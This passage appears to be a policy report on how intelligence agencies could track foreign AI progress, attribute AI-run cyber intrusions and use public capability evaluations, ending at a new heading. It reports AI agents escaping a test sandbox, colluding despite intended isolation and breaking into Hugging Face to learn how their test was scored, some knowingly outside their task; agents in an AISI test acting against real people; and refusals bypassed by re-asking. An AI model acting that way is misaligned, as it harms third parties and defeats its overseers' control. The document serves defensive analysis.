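Even when a laboratory keeps releasing models, its releases can give the wrong impression of its progress. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, recently gained unusually deep access to the American company Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Someone looking only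 at public models could have seen one jump and otherwise steady progress, but the acceleration became clear once internal models were included. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to learn this, and a Chinese laboratory is unlikely to cooperate with American intelligence agencies in the same way.

The best sources on an unreleased model are people who have used it and messages about its test results. Indirect signs can suggest where to look. If a site has run near full power for six months and its owner has released nothing, the owner may have a hidden model or just many cloud customers. Laboratories can restrict a model to a small team and keep it off networks that outsiders might reach. They also have reasons to exaggerate test scores, such as impressing investors, and a leaked score may also reach an intelligence agency.

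Military use is difficult to establish because an army can download an open-weight model without signing a contract or telling its developer. A lack of contact between a laboratory and an army is therefore poor evidence that the army is not using the laboratory's models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military purposes. Meta called the use unauthorised.

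Some evidence is public. The Chinese military publishes some of its purchase notices, which show what a unit wanted to buy but not whether it received anything that works. The House Homeland Security Committee devoted an annex of its November 2026 report to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and attached another annex that is classified. The classified annex suggests that lawmakers had seen relevant material they could not publish, but that material may not have concerned Zhipu. Traces left in victims' networks can show that somebody has used a model in an attack, but by then it is too late to prepare.

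### What went wrong over DeepSeek?

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, American technology shares fell sharply, and the chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Oliver Guest, a researcher at IAPS, later wrote that many policymakers "seemed to be completely caught off guard", although DeepSeek's importance had been discussed in some open sources months before.

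A lack of secret collection explains little of this. In December 2024, DeepSeek had published V3, the model on which it built R1, with a detailed account of its training. The company reported using 2,048 accelerators for about 2.8 million chip-hours. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would have drawn less than 3 MW, too little for a satellite analyst to pick out as a national AI project. On the assumptions used above for the 100 MW site, the training run took about 4 x 10^24 operations, roughly a sixtieth of the central estimate for that site. DeepSeek's figures left out its earlier experiments, and spies might have found out how many chips it had in total, but anyone could download V3 and see that it was good without knowing that number.

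The analysis may have been poor. An analyst who knew about the small cluster could have concluded that DeepSeek was a minor company, or trusted export controls to keep Chinese developers further behind. No intelligence assessment of DeepSeek from those months is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether analysts made either mistake.

Lack of attention fits the public evidence best. The information was available and some people had understood it, but it had not reached many of those who needed it. Guest's account is only a brief impression of how policymakers reacted, though, and agencies may have sent warnings that officials did not read. The right warning is also easy to pick out afterwards. Other Chinese start-ups had presumably been described as important too, and most of them never affected the stock market.

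If the problem was a lack of attention, more intercepts would not have solved it. A higher intelligence priority might still have helped, because it gives analysts a reason to spend time reading Chinese technical papers and officials a reason to read their analysis.

Kimi K3 caused a second surprise in July 2026, a year after the AI Action Plan had recommended monitoring foreign frontier projects. The people reported as surprised were mostly in the technology industry, so their reaction does not show that the recommendation failed. The industry may also have overreacted. An analyst quoted by WTOP News called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one over DeepSeek. The Korea Times reported that by mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth in a ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. To warn officials well, agencies would have needed to tell them that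 K3 was an important release and that its high ranking might not last.

### The case for technology net assessments

A net assessment compares the strengths and weaknesses of both sides, while an ordinary intelligence report covers only the foreign one. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, urged the incoming Trump administration to make net assessments a regular part of intelligence work. Its *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age* proposed that the National Intelligence Council and a new office for economic security and emerging technology first identify the technologies that will matter most. They would then compare American and foreign capabilities in each and brief Congress and the public every year.

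The comparisons would guide collection. If an assessment found that nobody knew how many advanced chips a Chinese company could make, the agencies would try to find out. The think tank wanted "techno-economic" subjects to rank higher in both the President's list and the NIPF, with some in Tier 1 or Tier 2. It also wanted collectors to look at a technology's future development as well as its current state. This is a sensible way to deal with lead times, because an agency that waits until a model is important has probably missed its best chance to recruit someone who worked on it.

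The argument rests on a claim that most collection and analysis still goes to traditional threats such as terrorism and weapons. That is plausible, but the memo gives no figures, and how the budget is divided is secret. As its other main evidence, the Special Competitive Studies Project wrote that commercial vendors and independent researchers were ahead of the agencies on subjects including Chinese chip production, and that clandestine collection was lacking on many techno-economic issues. This could support either sending more spies or buying the vendors' reports. The think tank wanted both, and proposed adding at least 100 people to a new open-source centre. Those people would also cover lower-priority subjects such as migration, freeing secret collectors for harder targets.

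The proposal gives less guidance on which technologies should come first. "Techno-economic" could cover chips, batteries, finance and much else, and the memo does not rank frontier AI or AI agents among them. The term also covers both security and commercial competition, but under Executive Order 14086 only security can justify collecting trade secrets.

The memo also recommended that the CIA and the National Security Agency develop covert ways to disrupt adversaries' AI systems. A foreign laboratory that expected sabotage would have more reason to hide its best models, which would make the net assessment harder to write.

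CAISI's tests supply part of the comparison, because they run Chinese and American models on the same tasks. A full net assessment would also need to cover unreleased models on both sides and how well each country's armed forces use them. The American half is hard to assess too, because private companies own almost 94 percent of the computing power in the United States, by Egan and colleagues' figures, and decide most of what the government learns about models still in development.

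## How can agencies recognise and attribute an autonomous cyber operation?

A laboratory can keep an unreleased model secret for months, but an attack using that model leaves traces on the victim's computers. An agency investigating such an attack must establish whether an AI system acted, how much a human directed it, which model it used, and who is responsible. The victim's records may show that an AI system was involved, but they seldom show who was responsible.

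### What a victim's records can show

Suppose a water company discovers that an intruder carried out 6,000 actions on its network in one night. No person types that fast, so the intruder used software, but it could have been an automatic scanner of the kind hackers have used for decades. Speed is better evidence of an autonomous operation when the intruder also adapts. If the intruder gets an error message from an unusual billing system and seconds later tries something suited to that system, a fixed script is an unlikely explanation.

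The techniques used in an autonomous operation may look familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a note on the July 2026 attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face, describes the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. An analyst who compares an operation's techniques with those of known groups could easily conclude that a skilled person carried it out.

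Human direction is harder to see. A supervisor reads the agent's report and approves its next step on the attackers' own computers, so the water company would notice at most a pause, which could equally be due to the agent's server being busy.

Logs don't normally identify the model either. They record the commands that reached the network, and several models could have produced the same ones. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company has a record of their requests.

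Investigators have traditionally attributed intrusions by comparing their servers, code, targets and working hours with those of known groups, and have treated great skill as a sign of a state. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because AI gives lone hackers abilities that used to require a well-funded team.

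Some hypothetical numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose states carry out one in ten serious intrusions, and that 60 percent of state operations but only 5 percent of the others reach a certain level of skill. An intrusion at that level then has a 57 percent chance of being a state's work. If AI raises the figures to 80 percent for states and 40 percent for everyone else, the chance falls to 18 percent. Skill would still be weak evidence of a state's involvement, but an analyst who kept using the old odds would wrongly attribute many ordinary crimes to governments.

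Account records can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked up the key's owner would have found the victim.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic found the Claude Code campaign because it supplied the model. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations where it thought appropriate and contacted the authorities. Many of the individual requests looked like legitimate technical work, so Anthropic detected the attackers from their sustained pattern of activity. It disclosed the campaign on 13 November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and named the group GTG-1002. No public account shows that a victim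 or an intelligence agency had noticed the campaign earlier.

The operators chose roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They entered each target into a framework they had built, which split the attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Most of their tools were open-source programs that professional security testers use.

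Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations, which confuses targets with victims. SC Media calculated a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent and noted that this could mean either that the defences held or that the method had serious limits. Claude's mistakes partly support the second explanation. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

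### What does "80 to 90 percent" measure?

Anthropic used the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity to estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It did not publish the calculation, and the estimate depends heavily on what one counts.

In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. Claude therefore accounted for between 86 and 99 percent of the total time. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours stealing a database and the operator spent five to twenty minutes, which gives almost the same range.

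Measured by critical decisions instead, the AI's share was zero. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that humans had to make perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. People chose the targets and approved the move to active exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described to CyberScoop as the hardest part of the system and "human intensive".

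The campaign still counts as an autonomous cyber operation, because Claude made most of the tactical decisions. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, so a state with a few hundred trained operators could attack many more targets. It would still need someone to approve the next step, however. This human part is more useful to an intelligence agency than the automated part, because the agency can try to identify that person, intercept their messages or recruit them.

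Anthropic's announcement originally gave a rate of "thousands of requests per second". A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second, which is slower by a factor of at least several hundred. Anyone who had used the original figure as an indicator of AI-run attacks would have been looking for a request rate that had not occurred.

### Was it China?

Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its report did not explain why. Klein later gave CyberScoop some of the reasons, but said he could not disclose everything. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched what the Ministry of State Security would probably want. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

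The working hours are weak evidence, because a private company in the same time zone would keep the same hours and anyone could imitate them. The overlaps in infrastructure could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders could not check them. SC Media noted at the time that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought a Chinese state group would more naturally have used its own private model, since an American provider was likely to catch it. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A more ordinary explanation is that Claude was better at the work than anything else they had. The public evidence fits both explanations, but the sample is biased, because a group that runs its own model will never appear in an American provider's misuse reports. The published cases probably make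 attackers look more dependent on American AI than they are.

Other critics objected to how little Anthropic had published. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that other defenders can search for. He added that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up, how often humans had stepped in and how reliable the results were. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff" in a BleepingComputer article that the AI Incident Database reproduces. BleepingComputer had asked Anthropic for technical information and received no answer.

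Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. This partly answers Beaumont, because those organisations could search their networks. It does not answer Easterly's questions, and an ally's intelligence service without such an agreement would have had little information beyond press reports.

Anthropic disclosed more in its September 2026 report. It listed indicators for a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine, and said its attribution was consistent with public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had already described one of the operation's methods in July. Companies that see different parts of the same activity can check each other's findings, which nobody could do publicly for GTG-1002.

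### The attack that no state ordered

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could tell that an agent framework had run the campaign, but it did not know which model was used and named no operator. It thought the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

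Neither was right. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and for the test it had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the environment from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face to look for material that could help them pass the test.

For several days each company had only part of the evidence. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

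- On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal systems. Staff traced it to the hacking test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with another company, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also come across an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account.

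OpenAI's security team had an alert on 19 July but needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect it with the break-in. OpenAI's first announcement, which said that its own security team had discovered the activity, is therefore true only of the alert. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes the irony that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for help in cancelling the credentials.

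*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had also missed earlier signs. On 27 June a tool detected agents probing the internal research network. Staff traced this to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. It had therefore recorded the relevant behaviour two weeks before the break-in, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand its significance. An intelligence agency with the same alerts would have needed someone better able to interpret them.

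### Motive and direction

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments while it was active. OpenAI's staff had set the test, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that any person chose Hugging Face as a target or approved any step of the intrusion.

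The investigators could also read the agents' recorded reasoning, which changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Hugging Face had reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to the timeline quoted in Schneier's (2026) *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The later investigation also found that some agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, although Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating.

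These records have weaknesses of their own. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They judged that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, though they wrote that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions.

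Even identifying the model involved was complicated. An internal research model carried out most of the operation, but a version of the commercially available GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards was also involved. OpenAI first called the main model "pre-release" and a week later said it had never intended to release it. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends dated corrections like this one because they preserve what the organisations knew at each point. Agencies would be wise to treat the first account of any such incident as provisional.

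### Searching by foreign actor

A collector who started from the NIPF's pairs of topics and actors would have asked which foreign government or criminal group was behind the Hugging Face attack, but none was. GTG-1002 made China an obvious suspect, and by 2026 Anthropic had found similar methods among every type of attacker it investigated, so many other suspects were plausible too.

If OpenAI's agents had instead broken into a Chinese ministry, investigators in Beijing might have traced the attack to an American company and reasonably suspected the US government. American officials would then have had to explain an operation they knew nothing about.

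A requirement could instead start with the event and cover serious intrusions run by AI agents, whoever is responsible and whether or not anyone intended them. This would also lead investigators to American companies, where US intelligence agencies face strict limits on what they may collect. The FBI would often be better placed to investigate, and in this case Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

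### Who holds which evidence?

| | What it can usually see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its models, account details, the model's output | Most of what happens inside the victim's network, and attacks that use other models |
| Cloud host | Who rented a server, when it ran and where it connected | The instructions the agent received |
| Victim | Commands, misused credentials, missing data | The model and the people directing it |
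| Intelligence agency | Intercepted messages, informants, links to earlier operations | Company records that nobody has shared |

Evidence of an autonomous operation can be spread across several companies. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents used an account on each of four outside services, including one to relay their traffic and another to store data. They also used public text-sharing and screenshot websites. An investigator might have to approach each company separately, and some would have deleted their logs by then.

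The victim may have trouble interpreting even its own evidence. After American AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from Z.ai that it could run on its own machines without sending the stolen credentials to anyone else.

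### Proposals for a clearing house

A clearing house would be an office that receives evidence from AI companies, cloud hosts and victims and looks for matches. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended something similar, an information-sharing centre for threats to AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Under more ambitious proposals, governments and industry would agree on standard incident reports that also cover strange behaviour by a company's own AI agents.

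That extension would have been the useful part in July 2026. If an office had held OpenAI's incident records from 27 June and 5 July, it might have matched them with Hugging Face's evidence on 16 July, four days before the companies did. OpenAI could then have stopped its tests before the agents compromised more of its own systems on 19 July. This would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which was over by 13 July. The office could do much of this work by comparing credentials, hostnames and account names, without reading customers' conversations with AI models.

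Getting everyone to contribute would be difficult. A company that reports an attack by its own agents is admitting fault. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that, while drafting and editing, they had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. An intelligence agency would rarely hand over an intercept that could expose a source, and it might recognise its own operation in a victim's report and keep quiet. Section 701 of the Senate's intelligence bill would have agencies share threat information with AI developers, but in both cases the developer had evidence that the government needed.

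The office would also need common categories. A single label such as "AI-enabled attack" could cover GTG-1002, the Hugging Face incident and a criminal who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a fraudulent email. A more useful report would have separate entries:

- AI's role: advice, individual tasks, most tactical decisions or the whole operation.
- Human direction: who chose the target, and which steps a person approved.
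- Access to the model: the attacker's own account, a stolen account, an open-weight copy or a developer's internal system.
- Responsibility: a state, criminals, an accident or unknown.

Each entry would need a source and a level of confidence. The entry on responsibility would rest on Anthropic's assessment in the GTG-1002 case and on OpenAI's admission in the Hugging Face case. The Decoder lists further questions that METR has proposed for independent investigators, including which safeguards were active, whether an agent deceived people and whether different copies of a model colluded.

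METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so the first report would have to allow blank fields. On 16 July, Hugging Face could have filled in AI's role with some confidence, but very little else. If the form had required it to choose between a state and a criminal group, the clearing house would have started with a false entry.

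## How much can public research on AI capabilities tell governments?

Investigators who work out which model carried out an attack can often look up what else it can do. Epoch AI, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) all publish measurements of leading models that intelligence agencies can read for free. These measurements show fairly well how fast released models are improving. But in 2026 the strongest models became too capable for several of the tests to measure well, and no test can show who plans to use a model or against whom.

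### What the trackers measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many public benchmarks into one number per model, using a statistical method similar to the one CAISI applied to DeepSeek's models. This lets Epoch compare two models tested on different benchmarks, provided other models were tested on both sets. The index measures general ability, including mathematics, science and programming, so it is a poor guide to hacking ability, and a ten-point gain cannot be converted into a number of successful attacks.

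METR reports a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

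p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and p(t) is the model's chance of success. As in CAISI's method, σ produces a probability, and β controls how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it does not mean the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each task, so their times resemble those of a contractor on the first day.

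The margins of error are wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 percent range of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had logged no further update by 6 October, so its chart was already out of date when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September.

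AISI measures hacking more directly. Its narrow cyber suite consists of self-contained tasks, such as working out how a program functions without its source code or finding a way into a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of the time needed for the rest. It usually reports the horizon at 80 percent success, which is stricter than METR's headline figure. It stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes by this measure.

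The token limit keeps results comparable over time but makes models look weaker than they are. In separate tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attacker with more money should therefore succeed more often than models did in the published results, though with diminishing returns.

### From eight months to under five

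In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over two years, the horizon would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

AISI checked whether the faster trend depended on a single model. When it left out any one model, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range does not capture all the uncertainty, because the human times may be inaccurate and the tasks may be unrepresentative. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those.

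Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend implied. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, despite the token limit, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because its longest task takes a person only 12 hours. Without the token limit, models now succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

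Other evidence points to faster progress. AISI's analysis of METR's software results gave a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. According to Just Security, the success rate on expert-level challenges run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, was near zero until mid-2025 and reached 60 percent by late autumn. These results come from different sets of tasks, so a flaw in one set is unlikely to explain them all. They are less useful for estimating the current pace, because both AISI and METR have too few tasks that are difficult for the newest models.

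### Zero Energy

AISI also builds simulated networks, called ranges, to test whether a model can complete a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. An earlier version of the same model had done worse in AISI's tests, so an agency that watches only for new model names could miss an improvement like this.

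"The Last Ones" has weak defences and a route that its designers planted for the attacker. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the range in every completed run. The table takes its counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and its times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

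| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per success | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per success | – | $429 | $168 |

The models began on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no passwords. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator without any hints from AISI. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this on its earlier ranges.

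GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100 percent. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect record. A larger uncertainty is how the model would perform on other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI often tests models before release and had worked with the NCSC on the range's design. If its specialists misjudged the pace of progress this badly, intelligence analysts with less access should expect to be surprised too.

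The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the Windows protections for stored passwords. Automatic security software was running, but nobody was watching for intruders. A mistake in the router settings also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put behind another barrier.

AISI did not try larger budgets, more elaborate scaffolding or a human helper, any of which might have improved the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on a network like this one, but it does not establish a minimum success rate against a company with a security team, because the models did not face one.

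The NCSC's Peter Haigh made the same point about security teams in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, but he also thought Zero Energy might be more secure than many real networks.

The figures are easy to misread. Several headlines reported a time of about five hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. The median of 15.4 hours measures how long the model took, whereas a time horizon is based on how long a person would need. The five months AISI spent on construction do not show how long an expert would need to break in either.

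### Testing the HACCA forecast

The researchers who coined the term HACCA used METR's and AISI's figures to estimate when a HACCA could become feasible. Their full study sets the minimum at the work of ten experienced hackers over several months, while their Just Security article says "roughly tens". For the forecast, they used a simpler target, a 50 percent horizon of about 192 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work.

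They started with METR's time horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If that horizon doubled every seven months, it would reach 192 hours in the last quarter of 2028. They then took the horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes for hacking tasks in mid-2025 from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If it doubled every eight months, it would reach 192 hours in the second quarter of 2030. They described the resulting range, 2028 to 2030, as a naive extrapolation and a rough sketch.

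Both doubling times are now out of date, and the target is much smaller than the study's own definition of a HACCA implies. Ten people working for three months put in about 5,000 hours. Reaching that from METR's 16 hours in March 2026 would take log₂(5,000/16), or 8.3, doublings. The table repeats the study's calculations with AISI's newer doubling times and adds the 5,000-hour target.

| Starting point | Target | Doublings | At the slower pace | At the faster pace |
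|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 6.6 hours, December 2025 | 192 hours | 4.9 | October 2028 (7 months each) | August 2027 (4.2 months each) |
| Hacking, 1.3 hours, mid-2025 | 192 hours | 7.2 | Spring 2030 (8 months each) | Spring 2028 (4.7 months each) |
| Software, 16 hours, March 2026 | 5,000 hours | 8.3 | September 2031 (8 months each) | December 2028 (4 months each) |

The larger target makes the date later and the faster pace makes it earlier, so 2028 to 2030 is still a reasonable central guess, though the dates in the table span four years. The starting point is also uncertain because METR's tests become unreliable at 16 hours. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 32 hours, each date in the last row would be one doubling time earlier.

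Adding up ten people's hours probably overstates how long a task one agent must manage. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a hacking campaign can be divided in the same way, because ten people can search ten networks at once. A chain of decisions cannot be divided if each depends on the last. For example, a stolen account may reveal a new system, and the attacker then has to work out how to get into it.

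If the longest such chain would take one person a month, or about 170 hours, the target is only 3.4 doublings above 16 hours. That gives a date between spring 2027 and mid-2028. But somebody still has to coordinate the ten workers, and METR's tasks do not test coordination. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated among themselves to some extent, but over days rather than months.

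A 50 percent chance of success may also be too low for a campaign with steps the attacker can try only once. At 80 percent reliability, GPT-5.2's horizon fell from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes. Making up that difference would take about 2.8 more doublings, adding 11 months at the faster pace or 23 at the slower.

Results on software may not carry over to hacking. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. An intruder in a real network has neither, and one mistake can alert the defenders. METR has found that time horizons grew at similar rates in other kinds of work but differed greatly in length. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen and mouse were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If a campaign depended on that sort of work, the model's horizon would have to double another 5.3 to 6.6 times to match its horizon for software.

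A HACCA would also have to obtain computing power, pay for it and keep running when defenders tried to shut it down. Zero Energy tested none of these skills, and the least developed of them could determine when a HACCA becomes possible. All the dates in the table refer to when a HACCA might be technically possible, which could be well before or after anyone uses one.

### How much warning does the open-weight lag give?

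Most criminal groups and many governments cannot train a frontier model, but they can download an open-weight one. Defenders therefore have some warning between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model with similar abilities. In October 2025 Epoch used its index to estimate that this lag was about three months on average.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found a longer lag for hacking. It estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and also tested it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on the ranges. AISI treats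 the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

Epoch's estimate and AISI's don't conflict, because they cover different abilities and periods. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is more relevant to someone protecting a network, but defenders can use that time only once they find out what the closed model can do. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If the lag is still 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, so a company that first learned of the danger then would have one to four months to prepare. AISI thinks comparable open-weight models may appear in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

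The past lag may not hold for a jump this large. AISI cautions that its July estimate does not predict whether open-weight developers can match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, though better at hacking than GLM-5.2, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in government tests that month.

How long attackers must wait for a capability also depends on who they are. The GTG-1002 group used a closed American model directly, so the open-weight lag did not protect its targets. A criminal who wants to run a model on one gaming computer may have to wait longer, because Epoch has found that models small enough for such machines match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Defenders also cannot count on safeguards once a model's weights are released. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few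 times.

### What public research cannot see

Public testers can measure only the models they can reach. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR examined internal models at four American companies in early 2026, which it could do only because the companies let it. METR also warns that its chart does not cover every public model, because it lacks the staff to test each release.

Public research also misses what private tools can do. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents had used additional training and human expertise to surpass every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. Slater sells AI hacking tests, so he benefits if people think public benchmarks are inadequate, but AISI also believes that its simple setup understates what models can do. A foreign intelligence service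 could make the same improvements in secret without changing its model's public score.

Test scores also don't show intent or deployment. A high score for GLM-5.2 doesn't show whether a military unit has downloaded the model, what tools the unit has connected to it or which electricity company the unit intends to target.

The public record can also have gaps when a test goes wrong. During one of AISI's hacking tests in 2026, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations and could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A government that relied on AISI alone would have had few new measurements of the most dangerous abilities in the meantime.

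### Should governments publish cyber evaluations?

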